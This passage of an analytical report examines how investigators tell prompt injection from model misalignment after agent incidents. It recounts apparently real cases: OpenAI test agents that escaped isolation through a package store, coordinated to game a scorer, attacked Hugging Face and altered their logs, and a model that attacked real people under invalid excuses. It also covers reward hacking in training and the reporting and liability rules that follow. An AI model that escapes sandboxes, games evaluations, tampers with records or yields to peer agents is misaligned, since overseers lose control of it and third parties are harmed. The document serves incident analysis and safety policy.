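
### From directly instructed to indeterminate

To find where an action came from, Gruber and Hilgert work backward through the transcript. They look at the reasoning before the action and check whether it cites a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning. They then place the action on a scale with four values:

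- **Directly instructed:** the user asked for it.
- **Interpretively derived:** the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction.
- **Autonomously initiated:** the agent started it without a request.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

The leak would be directly instructed if the user had told the agent to send the consultant the bid file, and interpretively derived if the user had written "make sure the consultant has what he needs".

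The scale works less well for the two versions of the leak that matter most here. The user asked only for a summary in both, so both leaks would probably count as autonomously initiated. The scale measures how far an action is from the user's request, and it has no level for an action requested by someone else's text. An investigator would need to record that request separately, and would still need a rerun to find out whether the text had any effect.

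Like CaMeL, OpenClaw mislabels delegated instructions. When OpenClaw starts a second agent for part of a task, the first agent's instructions appear in the second agent's transcript as user messages. Here, an investigator can use the session identifiers to trace the instructions back to the first agent.

Gruber and Hilgert also found that the same request could leave different traces. When they asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. They conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the agent's inputs can't guarantee a single explanation for what it did.

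### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without its usual safeguards and meant each to work alone, with no internet access. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers.

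OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 2026. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning.

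The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. Many had impossible tasks, because nobody could retrieve the flag through the flaw they had to use. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without using that flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their method, so they looked for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

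METR found no outside attacker behind any of this. The text that influenced the agents came from other agents, about 95% of them running on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. A message on the board was therefore external to the agent that read it, but a model of the same kind had usually written it. Das and colleagues had produced this on a small scale in their experiments, when a later agent followed a note left by a misaligned one.

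### What the agents already wanted

The agent that started the main board can't have got its aim from the board. It was already looking for a way around its task when it discovered it could leave messages, and its first post asked for ideas. Its instructions had said to use only the specified flaw, so it was ignoring a clear limit before it had heard from anyone.

METR examined the reasons later agents gave for joining the attack by having a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined. The model listed each agent's apparent motives, and most agents had several.

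| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

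Almost all of the agents wanted something that would help them cheat on their own task, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment. This suggests that agents mostly joined for reasons they already had. But METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and an agent's stated motive may not be its real one. Some of these motives also depended on the board. An agent that wanted information about the scorer might never have looked for it at Hugging Face if other agents hadn't said it could be there.

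### What they read from other agents

Agents got the means for the attack from the board. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and later found a way to read files on the company's servers. After another agent confirmed the method, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly.

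That jump gives a before-and-after comparison, as a rerun with one new piece of text would, but several things changed at once. The attack became possible, messages about it multiplied, and hundreds of agents could see that others had joined. So the jump could reflect opportunity as much as persuasion.

The 90% describes only agents that had already found the board, many of them while looking for ways to cheat, so it also doesn't measure how often the model would attack a company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of them.

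Some agents also used messages to persuade others. A coordinating agent appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents with little of their budget left and urged them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but decided to go ahead. METR didn't confirm that it followed through.

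This is better evidence of influence than the attack itself because it went against the agent's own interest, although the agent believed it had little left to lose. The pressure concerned experiments on the scoring system, and METR doesn't describe recruiters pushing agents into the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a clearer case. An agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent accepted this as authorisation and continued, although no agent on the board had authority to give it.

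In that case, a message seems to have overcome the agent's objection. But the agent was already preparing the attack when it objected, so the message didn't give it the idea. The agent might also have continued after its pause without the message. Only reruns from the moment it paused could show whether it would have.

Messages could also restrain agents. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. Agents evidently gave weight to what their peers told them, whether it made their behaviour better or worse.

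### The agents that declined

At least one agent refused to take part. It worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and wrote, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." That wording is METR's paraphrase, because OpenAI limited how much of the original reasoning METR could publish. OpenAI describes other agents that saw the attack on the board, called it clearly unethical and disengaged.

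These refusals show that reading the board wasn't enough to make an agent join. But the agents that refused didn't necessarily have different values, since most agents ran on the same model. Chance could explain some of the refusals, and so could differences in the messages an agent saw first, the state of its task and its remaining budget.

Most agents that had doubts carried on anyway. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave one reason from the task and one from the board, and the transcript doesn't show how much each contributed. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

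Most of the attack probably required both the board and the agents' existing aims. An agent with an impossible task might still have cheated without the board, but it would have been much less likely to find the credentials and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems on its own. Agents unwilling to cheat would have had no reason to join the project described in the board's messages.

### What OpenAI found in training

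OpenAI names four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed: cheating to earn reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. METR's findings support all four as descriptions of what happened. OpenAI also explains where some of them came from, which METR had no mandate to investigate.

OpenAI searched its training records with monitors that read the chain of thought. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the environment that held the original, copied it, and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common over one of the training runs that produced the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't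 have, increased sharply.

The earliest cases are the most informative because neither agent had a message board to learn from. On May 8, during training, an agent couldn't reach the files it needed and tried to get internet access through the package store. On May 12, another agent with a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. By July, the model had trained in an environment where a message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this made it more likely to come up with the idea of building one.

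The line between context and training therefore moves over time. In May, a note from another agent was part of the context. If an agent used the note and earned a reward, training made the model more likely to behave that way again, even without the note. By July, the model had learned part of the behavior that such notes had first prompted.

OpenAI's account is plausible, and the company had data that outsiders didn't. But its evidence shows only that the behaviour increased during training, which doesn't establish that training on those rewards caused the attack. OpenAI also tuned its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour already known from the incident. To confirm the link, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without those rewards and give it the same test.

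The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that hadn't solved their task usually had longer to look around because they hadn't finished, so the ratio of 47 combines the effect of being stuck with the effect of extra time. OpenAI found separately that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

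After the incident, OpenAI also built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task, and found that the rate could drop by a factor of more than 100 with the system prompt and software that its customers use. Training could still have caused the behavior, because instructions can suppress a habit whatever its origin.

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The combination may be rare, but once those conditions were in place, joining was the normal response among agents on the board.

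### The questions METR couldn't ask

In July 2026, before its work at OpenAI began, METR published a post outlining what an independent investigation of an AI's tendencies after an incident could cover. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation resemble ones from that post: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which is whether the nature of the test contributed.

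The investigation left out three other topics from the proposal:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it.

These topics would do the most to separate a model's own tendencies from the influence of its context. The first two concern how the model behaves elsewhere, which is the clean-context half of the working test, and the third directly concerns training. METR could describe the agents' reasoning in great detail, but it had to leave OpenAI to explain where that reasoning came from. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check the report's claims.

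METR also couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI says its own researchers had no access either. Deactivating the model was sensible, since it had just broken into another company, but this prevented the most useful experiment, which was to give the model the same impossible tasks with no board, with a board that held only technical information, and with a board that also held orders and encouragement.

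Agents had altered some of the action records in about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators cannot assume that logs are accurate.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description. The analysing model played this down, and a second analysis suggested that it was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

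METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

### A real attack replayed in simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month and was able to run the model again. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28, 2026, during a routine test.

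AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

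UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model in a simulated version of the test. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. On its face, the attack looks like an honest mistake by a model that thought no real people were involved.

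If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, it should attack less often when told that the maintainer is real. UK AISI tested this by changing only that fact. It told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall.

The belief stated in the reasoning therefore probably didn't cause the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The simplest reading is that Mythos 5 tended to do whatever the task seemed to require, and that its reasoning was an excuse.

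Gemini stopped resisting shutdown once Rajamanoharan and Nanda clarified its instructions, but Mythos 5 kept attacking after it received an equally relevant fact. These results suggest that Gemini's resistance came from its context and that Mythos 5's attacks came from its disposition.

A model may not believe its prompt, however, and in these replays the people really were simulated. Mythos 5 could have detected signs of this that it didn't mention, and reached the right conclusion for reasons other than the ones it gave. That defence is weaker for the original incident, where the model reasoned in the same way but the people were real.

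The direct questions are also hard to interpret. Asking a model whether an attack would harm someone makes it think about harm, which it might not do while working on the task. Its answer therefore doesn't show whether it knew about the harm and went ahead or didn't consider it until someone asked. Either failure would be the model's own, but the two would need different training to correct.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rates may not hold outside tests.

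The invalid excuses can mislead anyone reading a chain of thought. If a model concludes that its targets are fictional, a monitor may accept this and become less suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

Both organisations had a stake in where the blame fell, because the attack reflected badly on Anthropic's model and AISI had chosen to leave the internet connected. Blaming the model could have suited AISI, but Anthropic didn't play down the model's part and called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, and has since tightened its security and monitoring.

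### When the operator supplies the false belief

Four earlier incidents involving Claude show how a model can get the same belief from someone else. Anthropic says all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

If Claude wrote in one of these runs that its targets weren't real, it was repeating what the operator had told it. The sentence might look the same as one from Mythos 5 in AISI's test, but an investigator could trace this one to the operator's instructions. The operator's false statement wasn't prompt injection, because nobody had planted it to cause harm, but it could have had much the same effect.

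After finding the false statement, investigators still need to test how much it mattered. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking after AISI removed the excuse. Anthropic's four cases need the same experiment, with instructions that correctly say the internet is live. If Claude then stayed within the test, the operator's mistake would explain most of what happened. Otherwise, the mistake would have exposed a tendency the model already had.

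Anthropic also looked for other cases by scanning a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It helps show whether an incident belongs to a broader pattern, which is one of the topics missing from METR's work at OpenAI. But a search for internet access can't find the same tendency in runs where the model had no internet access to misuse, and this one relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently.

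## What a wrong diagnosis costs in response and accountability

A company whose agent has leaked a file has to decide whether to act against the suspicious text, the model or both before it can be certain of the cause. It may also have to notify a regulator and answer claims from the people it harmed. The cause matters most for the repair and less for reporting and liability, which under most of the relevant laws depend on the harm and the company's precautions, and only occasionally on why the model acted.

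### Two mistakes and what they leave in place

Suppose the consultant did hide sentences in the folder, but the company decides that its model tends to overshare. It replaces the model and runs the new one on the same folder. If the new model follows the hidden sentences, the leak happens again. If it ignores them, the company will probably conclude that the old model was the problem and leave the sentences there for the next agent to read.

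Retraining the old model could hide the cause. OpenAI found that an agent penalised for suspicious reasoning kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A model penalised for its reasoning about the bid file might likewise stop mentioning the planted document while still following its instructions. Nobody seems to have tested this with planted text.

The opposite mistake is to blame an injection for the model's own deceptive reasoning. Suppose the consultant's folder is harmless, but the company mistakes an oddly worded note in it for an injection and blocks the consultant's files. The model still reasons deceptively in every other folder and at every other company that uses it. The developer never learns that the model needs work, because the company has closed the case as an outside attack. The company may also accuse a consultant who did nothing wrong.

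Even a correct diagnosis can lead to an incomplete repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the October 2026 survey that warned against retraining a model when its memory should be quarantined, points out that showing recovery takes more proof than showing an attack works. One success is enough to show that an attack works, but to show recovery, an operator has to check every place from which the planted idea could act again. An agent might copy the consultant's sentences into a summary and later turn the summary into a rule for handling acquisitions. Deleting the original document would then leave the rule in place, looking like company procedure.

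### Measured costs and argued ones

Researchers have partly measured the risks of both mistakes. In the poisoned-memory experiment, a planted document was still reducing compliance after 20 sessions, which gives some idea of what a company risks by leaving one in place. Leak rates in clean contexts ranged from 0 to 98% across models, which gives some idea of the risk of leaving a model's own habit uncorrected.

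The remaining claims rest on argument, since no study appears to have counted how often operators make either mistake or tested what happens when a model is retrained while its memory stays poisoned. The survey draws on 683 papers and finds little evidence about repairing the copies and summaries made from a bad memory, or about whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. Most tests stop once a defence has blocked the harmful act, so they don't show whether its cause was repaired.

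### How sure to be before blocking only the source

A simple decision rule shows how much confidence a company needs. Let p be the probability that planted text caused the leak. L_m is the loss from missing misalignment, and L_i is the loss from missing an injection. Assume for now that there is only one cause and that each repair works if it matches the cause:

expected loss from blocking only the source = (1 − p) × L_m

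expected loss from repairing only the model = p × L_i

Blocking only the source is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which happens when:

p > L_m / (L_m + L_i)

Suppose a company's loss is 9 if it misses misalignment and 1 if it misses an injection. Blocking only the source of the injection is then the better choice only if p, the probability of an injection, exceeds 0.9. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is 1.8 from blocking only the source and 0.8 from repairing only the model. The company should therefore repair the model, even though an injection is four times as likely as misalignment.

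That is a demanding standard for the evidence. In familiar applications, an alarm from Kale and Vishwanath's better-trained injection probe multiplied the odds of an injection by about 5.6. Starting from even odds, an alarm would raise p to 0.85, which is still too low. That figure also overstates p, because the planted text may have had no effect. A good set of reruns could provide much stronger evidence.

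The 9-to-1 ratio is only an illustration and can easily reverse. Suppose a model leaks in 2% of tasks and will run 50,000 more before anyone notices, causing 1,000 leaks. A planted document that causes a leak 90% of the time would cause only 90 leaks if agents read it in 100 tasks. If every leak does the same damage, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,090, or about 0.92. If the document were instead in a shared store that agents consult in 5,000 tasks, it would cause 4,500 leaks and the threshold would fall to 0.18. Blocking only the source would then make sense even if misalignment were the more likely cause.

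A company can also make both repairs. If doing so adds a cost of 0.5 in the original example, it beats either repair alone when p is between 0.5 and about 0.94. Most real investigations probably end with p in that range.

Removing the planted text and retraining the model also makes sense when the leaks have both external and internal causes. If hidden sentences raise the leak rate from 30% to 90%, it makes little sense to ask for the probability of "an external cause". Removing the sentences would still leave the 30%, and training away the leaks in clean folders might leave the model just as likely to follow the next planted passage.

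### Containment that works for either cause

Some steps don't depend on p. The company can suspend the agent's outgoing email, revoke the passwords and keys it held, and require a person to approve anything sensitive. A rule that restricts the bid file to people on its reader list will stop the email whether the idea came from a document or from training. The company can also ask the consultant to delete the file, which is worth doing even if the consultant planted nothing.

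The company should next copy the transcript, the documents, the memory store, the settings and the exact model version before changing any of them. It should do this promptly, because some records, such as OpenClaw's running logs, disappear quickly. It should quarantine suspect documents and memories so that investigators can retrieve them but agents cannot. Investigators should also keep access to a withdrawn model. For example, after deactivating its research model, OpenAI could have let investigators rerun it on an isolated system.

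The company should then look for related cases in other tasks that used the same model and in other agents that read the same documents. It can wait for the evidence before retraining the model, permanently banning a source or accusing the source's author.

The timeline of the attack on Hugging Face shows why containment shouldn't wait for a diagnosis either. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, assembled it largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package store. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the test on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 10 and 13. Stopping the test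 on June 27 or July 5 would have prevented that attack, whatever had caused the agents' behaviour.

### Hijacked agents and rogue agents

Security teams often record incidents under categories from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, has separate entries for "Agent Goal Hijack" (an attacker redirects an agent's aims), "Memory & Context Poisoning", and "Rogue Agents" (agents depart from their intended function or exceed their authority).

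OWASP's two categories don't correspond to the two causes of the bid file leak. The hijacking category concerns how an attacker got in, while the rogue category concerns the agent's conduct after it has begun to depart from its purpose, even if a prompt injection or a hijacked goal caused the departure. One incident can therefore belong to both, and an investigator who files a leak under "Rogue Agents" hasn't ruled out an attacker.

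The categories are more useful for choosing defences. OWASP recommends treating outside text as untrusted to prevent hijacking, and limiting what an agent can do without approval. For rogue agents, it recommends monitoring, isolation and a way to shut the agent down quickly. A company that has just had a leak probably wants all of these defences. But a count of past incidents by category would be a poor guide to how often models misbehave without an attacker.

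### Reporting in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model both count if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from events such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The fourth kind is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, and it must be reported even if no harm results.

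Neither version of the bid file leak would qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the agent concealed the email from the user who asked for the summary. The deception category requires that a model deceive its developer, so misleading customers would not trigger it, even if it happened every day.

The law's definition of a reportable incident doesn't mention the cause of the deception. A model that switched off its developer's monitoring and hid this because a planted document told it to would still have used deceptive techniques. But the incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour. A developer that blamed an outside attacker could argue that the episode exposed a weakness in one product but was not evidence of wider danger from the model. The cause could therefore determine whether the developer has to report.

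A similar question arises with "loss of control", which isn't in the law's list of definitions. An agent following a planted instruction is outside its developer's control but under someone else's. If a person died as a result, a regulator would presumably want a report whether or not this counted as loss of control, and a developer would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

Soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, Arnold and Llerena applied the deception category to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but it was unclear from the public account whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The category also requires that the behavior occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition was arguably met, because the evaluation tested hacking skills and wasn't designed to elicit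 an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy was an increase in catastrophic risk, since the attack had caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

State officials took the narrow view. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR's report, published 16 days later, found that agents had altered some records of their actions. That strengthens the case for deception, though not necessarily for catastrophic risk. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that the law makes reporting depend on facts that only an investigation is likely to uncover.

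Even a reportable incident produces little information about its cause. A California report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

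New York's RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of incident and requires the same details, but sets a shorter deadline. Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer therefore can't delay its report until it has settled the cause.

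Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They take effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's financial services department will oversee them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

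Part of New York's political agreement concerns outside causes. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), let developers describe the limits of their knowledge when an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. This would suit cases where someone else retrained an open model, but it wouldn't obviously help with prompt injection, which changes the model's input without modifying the model.

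California's rules are likely to change. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement from a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) add in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

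### Europe's separation of notice and explanation

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, so the definition applies equally whether the cause was a planted instruction or a habit the model learned in training. It covers any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

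Article 73 of the Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It doesn't have to know why the system misbehaved. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

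Under the same article, the provider must investigate after reporting, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Retraining the only copy of a model would seem to be such an alteration. A company that mistook an injection for misalignment and retrained that copy before informing the authorities could break the law and destroy the evidence of its mistake.

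Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It calls for a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs used and any failure of safeguards. An honest analysis of the bid file leak would therefore have to mention the hidden sentences. Nothing in the American state laws comes nearly as close to addressing planted text.

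| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Explanation of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Severe harm, or a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | A short description of the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | An investigation after the report |
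| EU code of practice | Serious harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A root-cause analysis |

The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face would fit that description more easily than anything on California's list, but it is less clear how the code treats an unreleased research model.

The code also lets the explanation follow the first notice, with a final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar arrangement for American laws, with a simple notice first and a fuller report once the emergency is over. This order seems right because authorities hear about the harm while they can still respond, and investigators get time for the reruns that might establish a cause.

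### The argument over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues argue that when companies and investigators call an agent "rogue" or "misaligned", they make a company's failures look like a machine's independent choices. OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened its own rules for some of the work, and resumed the test after an administrator-level breach. In their view, investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may make the company's defence for it. They propose treating such events as "AI model hazards", ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

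The limits on METR's investigation give this argument some support. METR could examine the agents' reasoning in detail, but agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the warnings. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that this left open what OpenAI knew and when. As a result, the public learned far more about the agents' goals than about why managers let them continue.

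Others think that preventing a recurrence requires an account of the model's behaviour as well. Arnold and Llerena want to know what prompts and incentives the agents had, because behaviour that appears only under strong pressure suggests a different future risk than behaviour that appears without it. METR's proposal for independent investigations also included examining how a tendency arose in training and how to correct it. Even if OpenAI had replaced its managers and closed every gap in its test environment, the same model could still have looked for forbidden shortcuts in another company's environment.

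Nguyen and colleagues are right that finding a tendency in a model doesn't excuse the developer. OpenAI itself says that training rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. The company chose the training tasks and the rewards, so a finding that the model was misaligned would be a finding about the company's own product. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far if they mean that a model's tendencies can't be usefully studied. Researchers can measure a tendency without crediting the model with human intentions, as leak rates in clean contexts show.

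Blaming an injection can protect managers just as well as blaming the model, because calling an agent "hijacked" or "rogue" leaves out who gave it its permissions. A company could describe the bid file leak as a sophisticated attack and never explain why an agent that read outsiders' documents could email confidential files without approval.

The legal cases so far seem to focus on OpenAI's conduct. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in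 new lawsuit* (2026). Neither accusation obviously requires a court to decide what any model was trying to do.

### Whether an attacker takes the blame

If someone did plant the hidden sentences, the company that ran the agent or the developer of the model might argue that only the attacker should pay. American negligence law limits this defence. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of court decisions, a third party's act, even a crime, doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act was part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

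An agent that reads outsiders' documents and can send email fits this description well. Giving it both abilities without safeguards is careless largely because an outsider might plant instructions in a document. Security agencies have warned about prompt injection for years, so a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

Pennsylvania's supreme court applied similar reasoning to data theft in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Hackers had stolen employees' personal data from a hospital group's computers, and the court let the employees' negligence claim proceed. It held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of data it stored on internet-connected systems, and that the criminals' involvement didn't remove that duty. The decision binds only Pennsylvania and didn't involve AI, but a planted instruction that makes an agent send out files looks much like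 another way of stealing them.

To win such a case, the claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, as well as that the harm was foreseeable. A company that limited who could receive the bid file but failed to stop a new kind of attack would be in a much better position than one that set no limits. If the diagnosis is injection, the argument is therefore about the agent's permissions rather than the model's training.

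A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else shares the fault. A company therefore cannot defend itself by blaming the model's own aims, but blaming an attacker can still reduce what it pays. This gives defendants in California a financial reason to blame an attacker, which is one more reason to want independent reruns.

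A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) defends this general approach, arguing that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. On that view, a court would not need to find a motive in the chain of thought.

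Europe's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, is stricter on the attacker defence. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage. One example in its explanatory text is someone exploiting a security weakness that made the product defective. But the directive covers injury and damage to consumers' property and data, so it wouldn't help a business that lost a confidential bid.

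The diagnosis still affects how much each party pays. If the consultant planted the sentences, the company can bring a claim against the consultant, and its claim against the model's developer is weaker because the company chose the agent's permissions. If the sentences had no effect and the model tends to leak files anyway, the developer is the more obvious target. A wrong diagnosis could therefore make the wrong company pay, even if the harmed party is compensated.

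### Victims who can't find the operator

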